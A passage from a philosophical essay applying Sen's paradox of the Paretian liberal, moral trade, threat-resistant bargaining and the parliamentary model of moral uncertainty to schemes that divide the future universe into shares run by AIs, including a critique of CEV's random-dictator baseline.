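Calling the swap an improvement may seem odd, since it leaves Ada surrounded by things she thinks shameful and Ben living austerely. The value $v$ that each gets from their own share falls from 1 to 0, while the value $w$ that each gets from the other's conduct rises from 0 to 2. Both are better off if that means that more of their preferences are satisfied, but probably neither is if it means that their own lives go better. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, argued that the paradox bears on how to interpret "preference" and "unanimity" as well as on which principles to accept. Much of the Pareto principle's appeal comes from cases, unlike this one, where people want what is good for themselves.

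The example is also a little contrived, since Ada cares twice as much about Ben's austerity as about her own. A believer who simply wanted as many austere shares as possible would be indifferent, because there is exactly one either way. A more ordinary case has the same structure. Suppose Ada raises cattle for slaughter and hates gambling, while Ben gambles and hates the slaughter of animals. Each gains 1 from their own practice and loses 2 from the other's, so each ends at −1 if both carry on and at 0 if both stop. Neither wants the other to live badly, and many people dislike a neighbour's vice more than they enjoy their own.

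The conflict disappears if people care more about their own shares than about each other's. If Ada and Ben each get 2 from their own share being used as they like and 1 from the other's, free choice gives each of them 2 and the swap gives each 1. Ada would still like Ben's share to be austere, and Ben would still like hers to be indulgent, but there is no longer an outcome they both prefer to free choice. In general, if each gets $g$ from their own share and $k$ from the other's, free choice gives both $g$ and the swap gives both $k$, so they both prefer the swap only when $k > g$.

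One proposed way out of the paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Blau in 1975 and several later writers, drops the demand that the rule work for all preferences and admits only those that are not "meddlesome". The four-state proof shows what meddling means using only rankings. Ada ranks the two states that Ben is supposed to decide between first and last, with her own pair in between, so the gap between his two states is wider for her than the gap between her own. Ben's ranking has the same shape, and the proof needs both. If either person didn't rank their own pair between the other's two states, at least one of the two unanimous preferences would be missing and the cycle would break.

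With two people, Sen's conflict arises only if both meddle. If only Ben meddles, Ada won't prefer the swap, so there is no unanimous preference to override. Ben is still discontented, but that gives Ada no reason to change anything.

With more people, letting each rule his own share can leave everyone worse off, even if each is tolerant of every neighbour taken singly. Suppose three shareholders would each like to build an enormous monument to himself. A monument adds 1 to its builder's total and lowers each of the other two's by 0.6, because they find it vulgar. Each is tolerant in that he minds any one other monument less than he likes his own. All three build, because building adds 1 to a person's total whatever the others do, and each ends up with $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$. All three would prefer a universe with no monuments, where each would have 0.

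With eight billion such builders, even a tiny irritation per monument would be enough if irritation adds up, though it may not, as with the casinos. The builders' preferences must also be nearly identical, because a single person who loved monuments would break the unanimity that the weak Pareto principle requires. Eight billion people will hardly ever be unanimous. Conflicts between a few shareholders whom everyone else ignores are much more likely, and in those the shareholders miss an ordinary Pareto improvement.

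Even where restricting preferences works, it is an uneasy solution for anyone who wants a secure right to her own share. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* applies the paradox to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which being free means that nobody is in a position to interfere with you arbitrarily, even if nobody currently wants to. This condition is formally very close to Sen's, and the essay argues that restricting preferences doesn't easily rescue it from the paradox. It is natural to expect this kind of freedom to last whatever other people come to want. A shareholder who can rule her share only because her neighbours happen to be tolerant could lose that control if their preferences changed.

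Some also hoped that the conflict might weaken if people could describe the same events differently. For example, Ada might call something indulgence that Ben calls art. But Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when rights take account of each person's perspective.

### When rights conflict with each other

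The philosopher Allan Gibbard found in 1974 that giving people rights can produce a cycle even without the Pareto principle. Suppose each shareholder can have a blue or a green sky. Ada wants hers to match Ben's, and Ben wants his to differ from hers. Each person's preference settles the social ranking of any two states that differ only in the colour of that person's sky.

Ada and Ben each start with a blue sky. Ben would rather have a green one, so the planner must rank "Ada blue, Ben green" above "both blue". Given Ben's green sky, Ada would rather have a green one too, so "both green" ranks above "Ada blue, Ben green". Ben then prefers blue, so "Ada green, Ben blue" ranks above "both green". Ada then prefers blue as well, so "both blue" ranks above "Ada green, Ben blue", even though the earlier steps placed it lower. This contradiction arises without using any unanimous preference.

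This needs more than minimal liberty, because each person must be decisive over two pairs of outcomes, but equal shares give them that and much more. The case is less silly than it looks, because a person who wants to stand out and another who wants to keep up with her are in the same position. The contests for status that Althaus expects could produce many such pairs of people.

Gibbard's first repair made a person decisive only where her preference is unconditional, meaning she would choose the same thing whatever the other person did. Ada's wish for a matching sky depends on the other person's choice, so it gives her no claim. Her taste for an austere share and Ben's for an indulgent one are unconditional, so they still give them claims. The repair therefore stops rights from clashing with each other but does not resolve Sen's original conflict. It would also be a strange rule for shares,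 because the shareholder who cares about fashion would lose her say over her own sky.

### Giving up a right, or settling it first

Gibbard also proposed that people should be able to waive their rights when insisting on them would leave them worse off. In the two-share example, the swap gives each person 2. Ada could insist on her right to an austere share, which would raise her from 2 to 3, but Ben could then insist on his right to an indulgent one, which would leave her with 1. She therefore does better to waive her right. The same is true of Ben, who would rise from 2 to 3 by insisting and then fall to 1 when Ada responded. Once both waive their rights, their unanimous preference prevails and the swap ranks highest.

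Sen objected that this always sacrifices personal rights and never the Pareto principle. When someone's wishes about her own life conflict with her wishes about other people's, the meddling wishes always take priority. A defender of Gibbard can answer that they take priority only over other wishes of the same person, and only because she ranks them higher. Forbidding her to act on that ranking would be a kind of paternalism. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that rights exist to protect a person from interference she doesn't want, and that she may give them up in exchange for something she wants more.

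For shares, it matters a lot who waives the rights. If a central system worked out from everyone's preferences which rights they would do best to waive, and treated those rights as waived, Ada might find herself in an indulgent share without having agreed to anything. She would get the available outcome she most wanted, but she could hardly say that she ruled her share. The system would also need to know everyone's real preferences, and the economist Edi Karni showed in 1978 how people can manipulate Gibbard's rule by cheating. It is much less alarming if a right lapses only when its holder gives it up herself, for example by contract. But then both people have to make the deal and keep it, and Sen pointed out that Lewd may have no way of ensuring that Prude really reads the book.

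Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also appeared in 1974, would leave personal matters out of the ranking. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world. Society can then rank any possibilities that remain and respect unanimity among those. Once Ada makes her share austere and Ben makes his indulgent, nothing is left to rank, so there can't be a cycle.

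Most people would imagine equal shares working roughly like this. Each holder decides what happens inside their own share, and collective decisions cover only what lies outside every share, such as where the borders run and what to do with unclaimed matter. The rule is simple and doesn't require anyone to know what others want. Its drawback is that Ada and Ben each get 1 and can both see that they might have had 2. On Nozick's own view they are free to address this by contract, but the rule itself doesn't give them a reason to.

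Nozick's approach also partly handles the coloured skies. Nobody has to rank the four combinations, since each person just picks a colour. But if Ada commits first, Ben picks the other colour and gets what he wants, and if Ben commits first, Ada gets what she wants. Besides giving each person control of her own share, the rule would therefore have to specify who chooses when and whether they may change their minds, because those details decide who gets what they want.

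### Permitted moves and preferences held back

Sen defined a right by its results. If Ada prefers one of her two states, society must not choose the other. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that this often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a right. Suppose Ada and Ben each choose a sky colour without knowing the other's choice. Ada guesses that Ben will pick blue and picks blue herself, but Ben picks green. She would have preferred two green skies, a state that differs from the actual one only in her own sky. On Sen's definition, society has violated her right, even though nobody stopped her from choosing green and she only guessed wrong about Ben.

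Gaertner and colleagues proposed describing rights with a *game form* instead. A game form lists the players, the moves each may make, and the outcome of each combination of moves. It doesn't include preferences. Ada's right to choose her sky means that "blue" and "green" are among her permitted moves and that no one else has a move that would cancel her choice. She keeps this right whether or not she likes the result.

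An equal-share scheme is easy to write down this way. Each shareholder's permitted moves are the uses of her own share that the rules allow, and the outcome is the list of everyone's choices. This seems to describe such schemes better than Sen's account does, because ELYSIUM and similar schemes offer people control over a region rather than a favourable ranking of states. It also shows why the skies example produced a cycle. The two holders' permissions were compatible, and the cycle came from requiring that both holders be satisfied with the result.

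A game form doesn't resolve Ada and Ben's dilemma. If their only moves are "austere" and "indulgent", they still end up with 1 each. Pattanaik himself, with Deb and Razzolini, showed in 1997 that several natural variants of Sen's impossibility return when rights are described by game forms. But Yoshihara (2005) concludes in a survey that liberal rights and the Pareto principle are generally compatible in this framework. Some game forms respect plausible liberal conditions and also have a Nash equilibrium (a combination of moves where nobody would gain by changing only their own move) with a Pareto-efficient outcome.

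These findings conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on which moves the game form contains. Suppose Ada and Ben each have an extra move, which is to take part in the swap if the other has also chosen this move, and otherwise to follow their own taste. If both choose it, the swap happens and each gets 2. If Ada switches to plain "austere", Ben's share reverts to indulgent and she gets 1. If she switches to plain "indulgent", Ben's share also reverts and she gets 0. So neither gains by switching, and 2 each is an equilibrium. Choosing the extra move can't hurt Ada either, since it gives her the same result as "austere" whenever Ben doesn't choose it. But the move is effectively a contract, and it works only if the choices are binding.

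Sen replied that a game form settles very little until someone decides which moves to permit, and that whoever decides must consider the consequences. This is a fair criticism of game forms as a complete theory of rights, and it applies to shares too. A list of permitted moves can stipulate whether a shareholder may outshine the stars in her neighbour's sky, send him messages he finds blasphemous, or create minds that suffer. But defending the list requires saying whose interests the moves affect and how much those interests matter.

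Sen's own solution, in a 1976 paper, keeps the rights intact and weakens the Pareto principle. People may have preferences that they don't want society to act on. Ada might wish that Ben lived austerely, and prefer the swap to what she has now, but think that his share is none of her business. If so, the planner should count only the preferences she wants counted. Her preference for the swap is then excluded, so the swap no longer has unanimous support and free choice stands. Sen showed that one person who respects other people's rights in this way is enough to prevent the conflict.

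For shares, the rule might be that each holder tells her AI which of her preferences about other people it may act on when it deals with their AIs. Ada could tell hers never to ask for anything concerning Ben's gambling, however much she minds it. This would leave her and Ben with 1 each instead of 2 on the original scale. Such restraint seems realistic, because people often decline to press a wish they think they have no right to press.

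Critics can ask in what sense Ada prefers the swap if she would turn it down when offered it. One could say that her respect for Ben's freedom is another of her preferences, and that, all things considered, she prefers the present arrangement. On that reading, there was never a unanimous wish for the swap, so the Pareto principle needs no weakening. Sen thought that a person can want something, and even be happier with it, while choosing on principle not to pursue it. An AI that follows Ada's extrapolated volition may not have to decide between these descriptions, because on either of them it should leave Ben's share alone.

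A more practical limit is that the rule depends on people volunteering. Cederborg's Bob, who thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, would presumably want that preference counted above all others. He can't produce a unanimous preference by himself, so Sen's theorem doesn't help him. But the rule wouldn't stop him from using anything else the scheme lets him bargain with.

### The theorem applied to training AI

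The theorem has also come up in discussions of training present-day AI. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) treats these raters as voters and argues that no democratic way of combining their feedback can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one of them, whatever the others prefer.

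Mishra illustrates this with two raters and three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. This example doesn't work as printed, because it produces no cycle. If A decides between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3, the resulting order is 2, 3, 1. The raters' only unanimous preference, for 3 over 1, agrees with that order. To copy Sen's example, B would have to rank them 1, 2, 3, which makes little sense for someone keen to deny that the party is fascist.

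The theorem still holds, but it is too weak to support Mishra's conclusion that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen showed only that every rule fails for *some* possible set of preferences. Whether a rule fails for the people who actually rate a model depends on what they want, especially how much they meddle.

Some later work treats training as a social choice problem but does not focus on personal rights. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a voting rule that picks among outputs at random, with odds that no other set of odds would beat in a majority comparison. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, where one person drawn by lot decides.

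Mishra recommends building a family of models, each aligned with a particular group or task, instead of one model for everybody. This is much like dividing the universe into shares, and it helps the same people. A student who doesn't want to meet racist language in her own conversations can have a model that avoids it, but someone who wants nobody anywhere to have such conversations will object to the other models in the family, even if her own avoids racist language.

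## Can trade between shareholders settle the matter?

Someone who hates what other people do inside their own shares can offer them part of hers to stop. An equal division gives her something to offer and gives them a clear right that they can trade away. Nesov relied on this when he suggested splitting the universe into equal parts and letting their holders trade. Trade might also deal with Sen's conflict, because the devout holder and the libertine holder could agree to the swap they both prefer.

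### Turning an objection into a price

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase discussed a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the two can bargain easily, the law determines who pays whom but not whether the cattle stay. The cattle will stay if they are worth more than the crops they ruin, whether or not the rancher must pay for the damage. If the crops are worth more, the cattle will go, either because the rancher would owe too much in damages or because the farmer pays him to remove them.

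The argument also applies to nosy preferences. Trampled crops are a physical loss, but the argument depends only on the farmer's willingness to pay to prevent it. Suppose Ben spends 10 units of his share on something that 99 other shareholders hate, and he values it as much as 15 units of ordinary use. If he stops, he can put the 10 units to ordinary use, so he loses 5 and will stop for any payment above 5. If each objector would give up to 0.1, together they can offer 9.9, which is enough for a deal. If each would give only 0.03, they can offer 2.97, and Ben carries on.

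Now suppose the objectors have a right to forbid the practice and Ben has to buy their permission. At 0.03 each, he can pay them 2.97 in total and still come out ahead, so he carries on, as before. At 0.1 each, permission would cost 9.9 and is worth only 5 to him, so he stops, as before. Equal shares give the right to Ben, so people with nosy preferences have to pay to satisfy them.

Trade is best at stopping practices that few people enjoy and nearly everyone hates. In a population of 100 where each objector would pay 0.1 for each person who stops, the objectors can outbid a practitioner only if there are more than 50 of them, so gambling continues if half the population gambles.

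Collecting the money may be difficult even when the objectors are together willing to pay enough. If 98 other objectors contribute 0.1 each, they can offer 9.8 without Ada, so she may keep her 0.1 and enjoy the result for free. If enough people reason like this, the deal fails. Pledges that bind only when enough others pledge would help, since nobody would pay into a failed collection, but people could still pretend to care less than they do.

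Trade is harder still for someone who wants a practice to disappear everywhere. Suppose the objectors would pay 100 to stop all ten people like Ben, but nothing to stop nine. A little over 50 could be enough to stop all ten, but each of them can hold out for most of the difference, and if they all demand more than 10, there is no deal. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, although some owners would refuse to sell. Unlike the collector, a believer who wants God honoured in every galaxy may be unable to accept a few exceptions.

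### Trading over morals

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gave that name to trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. Victoria offers to give 1 percent of her own income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he is happy to give up meat if several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price, and both think the trade makes the world better.

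People with opposite views on an issue can still trade over it. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, so their gifts would roughly cancel out. They agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead, which they both like. The cattle farmer and the gambler from the previous section could make the same kind of deal, with each giving up a practice the other hates.

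Some joint projects seem to help only one side. Suppose Ada and Ben each get 5 from working alone. If they work together on one person's project, that person gets 9 and the other gets 4. Neither will join the other's project without getting something in return. Ord suggests that they toss a coin to choose the project, which here gives each an expected 6.5, or that the person whose project they choose compensate the other.

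There has been surprisingly little moral trade so far. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Nader vote in a safe state. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to match Democratic donations with equal Republican ones and send the money to charity instead, but it closed, presumably for legal reasons, before any such trade took place. Ord thinks the main obstacle is a lack of trust. He also mentions that people may feel uneasy about putting a price on something sacred, which better contracts wouldn't change.

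The gains from trade are largest when people want different things. *Stratified Utopia* gives an example in which one side values nearby resources at 100 and distant ones at 1, and the other does the reverse. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5. If each then trades away the resources it values less, each gets 100, a gain of 49.5.

But this is ordinary trade, since neither side minds what the other does with its resources. A reader of the essay objected that some people would consider each other's utopias worse than nothing. For instance, one person thinks wild nature is full of suffering, and another thinks life in a world managed entirely by AI is a kind of torture. The author had no good answer for such cases but thought they were rare.

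People who care about similar things may also have less to trade. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters enormously but worship different gods. Each would gain more from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with each other, because no single act of worship can honour both gods. This is a problem for equal shares, because some of the bitterest religious disputes might also be the hardest to settle by trade.

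### When spite leaves nothing to trade

Spite limits trade in a simpler way. Suppose that each person's utility is her own gain minus $b$ times the other's gain. If Ada and Ben both gain $g$, each one's utility changes by

$$g - bg = (1-b)\,g$$

This is positive only if $b$ is below 1. An unequal split doesn't help, because if Ada gains $x$ and Ben gains $y$, she is better off only if $x > by$, and he is better off only if $y > bx$. Together these require $x > b^2x$, which is impossible for a positive $x$ once $b$ reaches 1. When $b$ is above 1, Ada and Ben are both better off if they lose equal amounts, so they could agree to destroy part of both shares.

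If only one of them is spiteful, trade is still possible. Suppose Ada has a $b$ of 2 and Ben doesn't care how she does. If she gains 3 and he gains 1, both their utilities rise by 1. Ada benefits only if she gains more than twice as much as Ben.

The critic who doubted that Bob's wish to punish heretics would survive reflection gave a similar example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each. One button makes twenty more cakes, and another makes torture. A heretic's utility is the cake she gets minus the torture she suffers. The fanatic's utility is his own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cake. If the fanatic gets eleven of the new cakes, each heretic gets one, and nobody is tortured, then each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains $11 - 9 = 2$.

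The critic admitted that this isn't especially fair. The fanatic is only one of ten people, but he gets more than half the new cakes because he resents what the others receive. If the heretics get $H$ cakes in total, he gains only if $20 - H > H$, so they can have at most nine. If he hated each of their cakes twice as much, they could have at most six, and three heretics would get none.

The outcome also depends on how much he values torture. When a heretic gives him one of her cakes, she loses 1 and he gains 2, because he has one more cake and the heretics have one fewer. When she accepts a unit of torture, she loses 1 and he gains only 1. If he valued each unit of torture at 3, torture would benefit him more than cake for the same loss to her, and the heretics might rationally agree to some of it in return for more cake, even under a rule that every deal must benefit everyone.

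The critic also argued that real fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that their spite rarely outweighs the gains. That is decent evidence about everyday trade, though a fanatic who buys bread may not know what the baker believes. Cederborg replied that no number of cakes would make Bob accept an AI that leaves heretics unpunished. One person like Bob can block any arrangement that needs everybody's consent, but he can't stop two other shareholders from making a deal.

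### Contracting for the swap

The devout Ada and the libertine Ben each get a payoff of 1 if both follow their own tastes and 2 if they swap. They can make a contract to swap, but each is then tempted to break it, because whoever goes back to their own taste while the other keeps the contract gets 3.

In the version of Sen's story quoted by Crooked Timber, Lewd and Prude also agree that Prude alone will read the book. In later replies to his critics, Sen doubted that such people would make or keep this contract. Lewd might want Prude to read the book and still think it wrong to bargain over another man's reading. If they did sign, somebody would have to watch Prude to make sure he read it, which Sen thought a strange way to protect liberty.

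Courts have also sometimes refused to enforce contracts of this sort. In 1866 an English court refused to make a prostitute pay for a carriage she had hired, because the coachbuilders knew she wanted it for her work. Whoever enforces contracts between shareholders would have to do so without judging whether the terms are decent, since Ada and Ben disagree about that.

Ada and Ben can enforce a deal without a court. Ord suggests that each side deposit money, which it loses if it breaks the deal. If Ada gains 1 by cheating and is certain to be caught, a deposit worth a little over 1 to her is enough. If she would be caught only one time in ten, it has to be worth more than 10. Alternatively, Ada and Ben can check on each other regularly and end the deal if either cheats. If Ada cheats, she then gains 1 in the first period, before Ben finds out, and loses 1 in every later period. She should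 keep her word if the later periods together matter to her at least as much as the first.

Distance makes this harder. If Ben's share is in another galaxy, he could cheat for millions of years before Ada found out. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, and enormous numbers of AI delegates to find deals that people would miss. Perhaps Ada and Ben could hand both shares to one AI built to carry out the swap. *Stratified Utopia* is less confident that agreements made now will bind anyone in the far future, because people whose values have changed may try to take back what they gave up. Victoria and Paul can end their arrangement whenever they like, but an unbreakable contract might leave Ben stuck with an austere galaxy long after both he and Ada had stopped caring about austerity.

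Ada may also refuse the swap because it requires her to make her own share indulgent. If she thinks that is a sin, she won't do it whatever Ben does in return. As Ord notes, people with strict moral rules can't trade by breaking them. But she can pay Ben to make his share austere. If both shares are austere, Ada has 3 and Ben has 0, so a payment worth 1.5 leaves each of them with 1.5. That is less than the swap would give them but more than the 1 they get without a deal, and only Ben's use of his share has to be monitored.

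Trades like this also need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which inspections can't provide. Victoria needs to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul needs to know that she wouldn't have given the money anyway. Ord thinks contract law can't supply this trust either, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. An AI that could work out Ben's extrapolated volition could probably tell whether he would have built casinos, but his own AI serves him, and he may not want it to reveal the answer.

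### Being paid to stop

Once people will give up resources to stop a practice, others can profit by threatening to start it. Suppose the 99 objectors would each give 0.1 units to prevent the practice, and a shareholder called Carl values it as much as 9 units of ordinary use. It would take 10 units of his resources, so he wouldn't do it if nobody else cared. But if he can convince the objectors that he is like Ben, he can demand up to 9.9 units from them for not doing it.

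Ord recognises the problem, and gives the example of somebody who thinks that animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because he thinks people would stop offering to pay if they came to believe that such offers make things worse overall. That seems too optimistic when there are many separate payers. Once Carl has started, each group of objectors may still do better by paying him, even though they would all be better off if nobody ever paid people like him. They would need some way to commit themselves to refusing.

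Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats are a serious danger to a future built on trade. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, which neither party to an ordinary trade has reason to think. They add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

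A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* estimates how much harm executed threats could do. Suppose they use up 1 percent of all resources. If a unit of resources can do as much bad as good, the total value falls from 100 to $99 - 1 = 98$. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good ones, it falls to $99 - 100 = -1$, so the future is worse than nothing. This negative result depends mostly on the assumption that bad things count for so much more, which many people would reject, but it requires only a small share of resources to be used badly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that it might be quite hard to prevent such threats.

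Threats could be banned, and most legal systems do punish blackmail and refuse to uphold contracts signed under duress, but it is hard to separate threats from honest offers. Ben, who really wants his casinos, and Carl, who only claims to, may both tell Ada, "Pay me or I will build them." A law that forbids the message also forbids Ben's honest offer to sell. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that existing law doesn't exclude every value-destroying threat, and takes this as a sign that an objective line may be very difficult to find. Its authors also say that they haven't looked into threats in much depth.

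### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

Another approach is to change how people divide the gains from a deal, so that the ability to hurt somebody earns less. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, starts from a rule called the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive". For two people who can pay each other, the rule gives Ada

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(u_A + u_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{val}(u_A - u_B)$$

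The first term is half of the most they could have together. In the second, "val" is the result of an imaginary contest in which Ada tries to get as far ahead of Ben as possible and he tries to stop her. This result affects what each receives, even though the contest never takes place. If Ben acquires a weapon that would cost Ada $1,000 and does nothing for him, he receives an extra $500 under the rule for not using it, so everyone has a reason to invent more harmful weapons.

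In the two-share example, the CoCo value gives Ada and Ben 2 each, the same as the swap. Now suppose Ben can also fill his share with something so vile that Ada loses 10 and he enjoys nothing. In the imaginary contest he would choose this, and the best Ada could do is end 9 behind. The rule now gives her $2 - 4.5 = -2.5$ and him 6.5, which leaves her much worse off than if they had never negotiated.

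Diffractor proposes that each person's fallback if talks fail should be something they would actually do, meaning their best response to the other's fallback. The two then split the gains from agreeing equally. If Ada's share is austere, Ben gets 1 from indulgence and 0 from the vile option, so he wouldn't choose the vile option. The fallback therefore gives each of them 1 and the deal gives each of them 2, the same as if the vile option didn't exist.

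The post presents this as a partial answer. There can be many such pairs of fallbacks, some much better for one side than others, and the proposal gives no way to choose among them. With more than two people, it must also specify whether those outside a coalition are cooperating or fighting among themselves. A commenter pointed out that people might change their own preferences before bargaining begins. Suppose Ben makes himself enjoy the vile option, so that it gives him 2 instead of 0. It is then his real fallback, with Ada at −9 and Ben at 2. Splitting the gains equally leaves her with −3.5 and him with 7.5, so Ben does even better through sincere malice under the new rule than he did by bluffing under the old one.

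*Convergence and Compromise* refers to Tobias Baumann's 2018 idea of surrogate goals, which may also make threats less harmful. Ada might give her AI an additional goal that it cares about as much as preventing torture, such as preventing the existence of platinum spheres of one exact size. An extortionist could then threaten to make the spheres instead of threatening torture, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat. This works only on people who want her resources, not on somebody who wants her to be miserable.

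### Burning one's own share to stop a neighbour

Roko's veto lets someone destroy some of a neighbour's resources, without anyone's consent, by destroying an equal amount of their own. Roko hoped it would remove the incentive to attack the whole system, since someone who hates a single computation could use the veto to stop it.

The veto also weakens Ben's bargaining position. He uses 10 units, so the 99 objectors must give up 10 to cancel him. If each is willing to give up at most 0.1 units, their total is 9.9, which is just too little. At 0.11 each, they would be willing to give up the 10, and Ben would lose all 10 of his units instead of keeping them for ordinary use, so he should stop without being paid. Equal shares had given him a right that others had to buy, but the veto removes most of that right's value once enough people object.

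Cederborg's objection about ten people who wipe out nine others depends on how little most people need. If mundane values need only a tiny part of the cosmos, as *Stratified Utopia* suggests, trade is easy, but people with such values can also use up nearly everything they own without missing it. The ten would each have a tenth of a share left, which is still a vast fortune when shares are measured in galaxies.

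A majority can do the same to everyone else. In another of Cederborg's examples, 55 percent of people burn 45 percent of all resources to destroy the 45 percent that the minority owns. That leaves the majority with a tenth of the original total, which is enough for them if their needs are modest. Requiring more resources for each veto would protect the minority better. If it took 100 units to cancel one, ten people could destroy less than a tenth of a share. But then ordinary objectors would hardly ever have enough resources to use the veto.

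The veto also lets the ten tell one person after another to change how she lives or lose everything, and they lose something themselves only when somebody refuses. Roko answered that the system must ban threats, much as countries ban protection rackets and punish them by more than they could gain. People could still protest in ways that leave both sides worse off, as in civil disobedience. He also argued that a majority determined to crush the minority would use its resources to prevent ELYSIUM from being built if ELYSIUM's rules stood in the way.

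Cederborg thought this confused people today with the AIs that would later represent them. The majority would lose nothing it cared much about if ELYSIUM protected the minority, so it had little reason to risk a fight beforehand. He also pointed out that the ten aren't bluffing. They would most like their victim to obey, but they would rather use up their spare resources to destroy her than leave her alone. A ban on threats might keep them from warning her, but they would still use the veto.

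## Why can a small hostile minority dominate a bargain?

When Ada offers Ben part of her share to close his casinos, both know that if he refuses, each will go on using their own share. In other designs, people bargain over everything at once, before anybody owns anything, so the designer must also decide what happens if the talks fail. This baseline matters a great deal because people compare every offer with it. One baseline, which philosophers devised for a different purpose, can let a tiny group of fanatics get almost anything they want.

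### Bargaining under an imaginary lottery

That baseline comes from work on moral uncertainty, which asks how someone should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, suggested that she imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. With ordinary voting, a theory she thinks 51 percent likely would win every time. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, though the parliament in fact always takes the option with the most votes. Because the delegates believe this, they have reason to bargain for even a small party's votes.

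Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to a view on which pigs also matter but clams don't, 10 percent to a view on which all animals matter, and 20 percent to an absolute ban on pork. Half of her delegates find the linguine acceptable, and only 30 percent the curry. But nobody strongly objects to the curry, while the few delegates who care about clams would concede a lot to avoid even a small chance of linguine. Newberry and Ord therefore expect the curry to win.

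Arbital applies this parliament to CEV, with people in place of moral theories. Each person has a delegate who represents her extrapolated volition, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do. Animal-rights activists, for example, could win protection for animals without seizing control of the AI, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything else.

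If every delegate votes for what the person she represents wants most, the imaginary lottery amounts to picking one person at random and letting that person decide everything, so people call it the random-dictator baseline. Newberry and Ord dislike the word "dictator" because they expect the delegates to agree on a compromise first. But how good a compromise each delegate can get depends on how much the others fear the draw.

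### What the fanatics can demand

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny number of fanatics who consider everybody else a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. The fanatics are sincere, unlike Carl, who pretended to want something so that others would compensate him for stopping. Cederborg has the delegates vote only once, on which AI should run the future, because separate votes could produce a cycle.

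One reader thought the argument would be clearer on a small scale, with five people, some cake and some spanking. Suppose four of the five like cake and the fifth is a sadist, and they value the three options as follows:

| | Cake for everyone | Mild spanking for the four | Severe spanking for the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| The sadist | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If they don't reach a deal, the four will vote for cake and the sadist for severe spanking. The delegates believe that severe spanking would then have a one-in-five chance of being chosen. That gamble is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2$ to each of the four and 2 to the sadist. Mild spanking for certain is worth −1 to each of the four and 5 to the sadist, so all five delegates do better with it and vote for it.

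The four would have been better off refusing, because the parliament actually decides by counting votes, and cake would have won four to one. They accept the spanking only because the rules make their delegates falsely believe that a lottery will decide the outcome.

Cederborg's argument has the same steps. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the greatest punishment unless they get a better offer, and they would gladly trade a small chance of it for a near-certain lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates also believe there is a small chance of the greatest punishment, and if it is bad enough, they prefer the certainty of the lesser one. Nearly everyone then votes for the lesser punishment.

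The lesser punishment can be horrifying. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for $10^{15}$ years. The heretics accept this as long as the AI can think of something far worse. The fewer fanatics there are, the worse the alternative has to be. If one person in a million is a fanatic, the alternative must be roughly a million times as bad as the lesser punishment. A clever AI with enormous resources could probably arrange that for heretics who care about every additional victim, but not for those who think that beyond some point all horrors are about equally bad.

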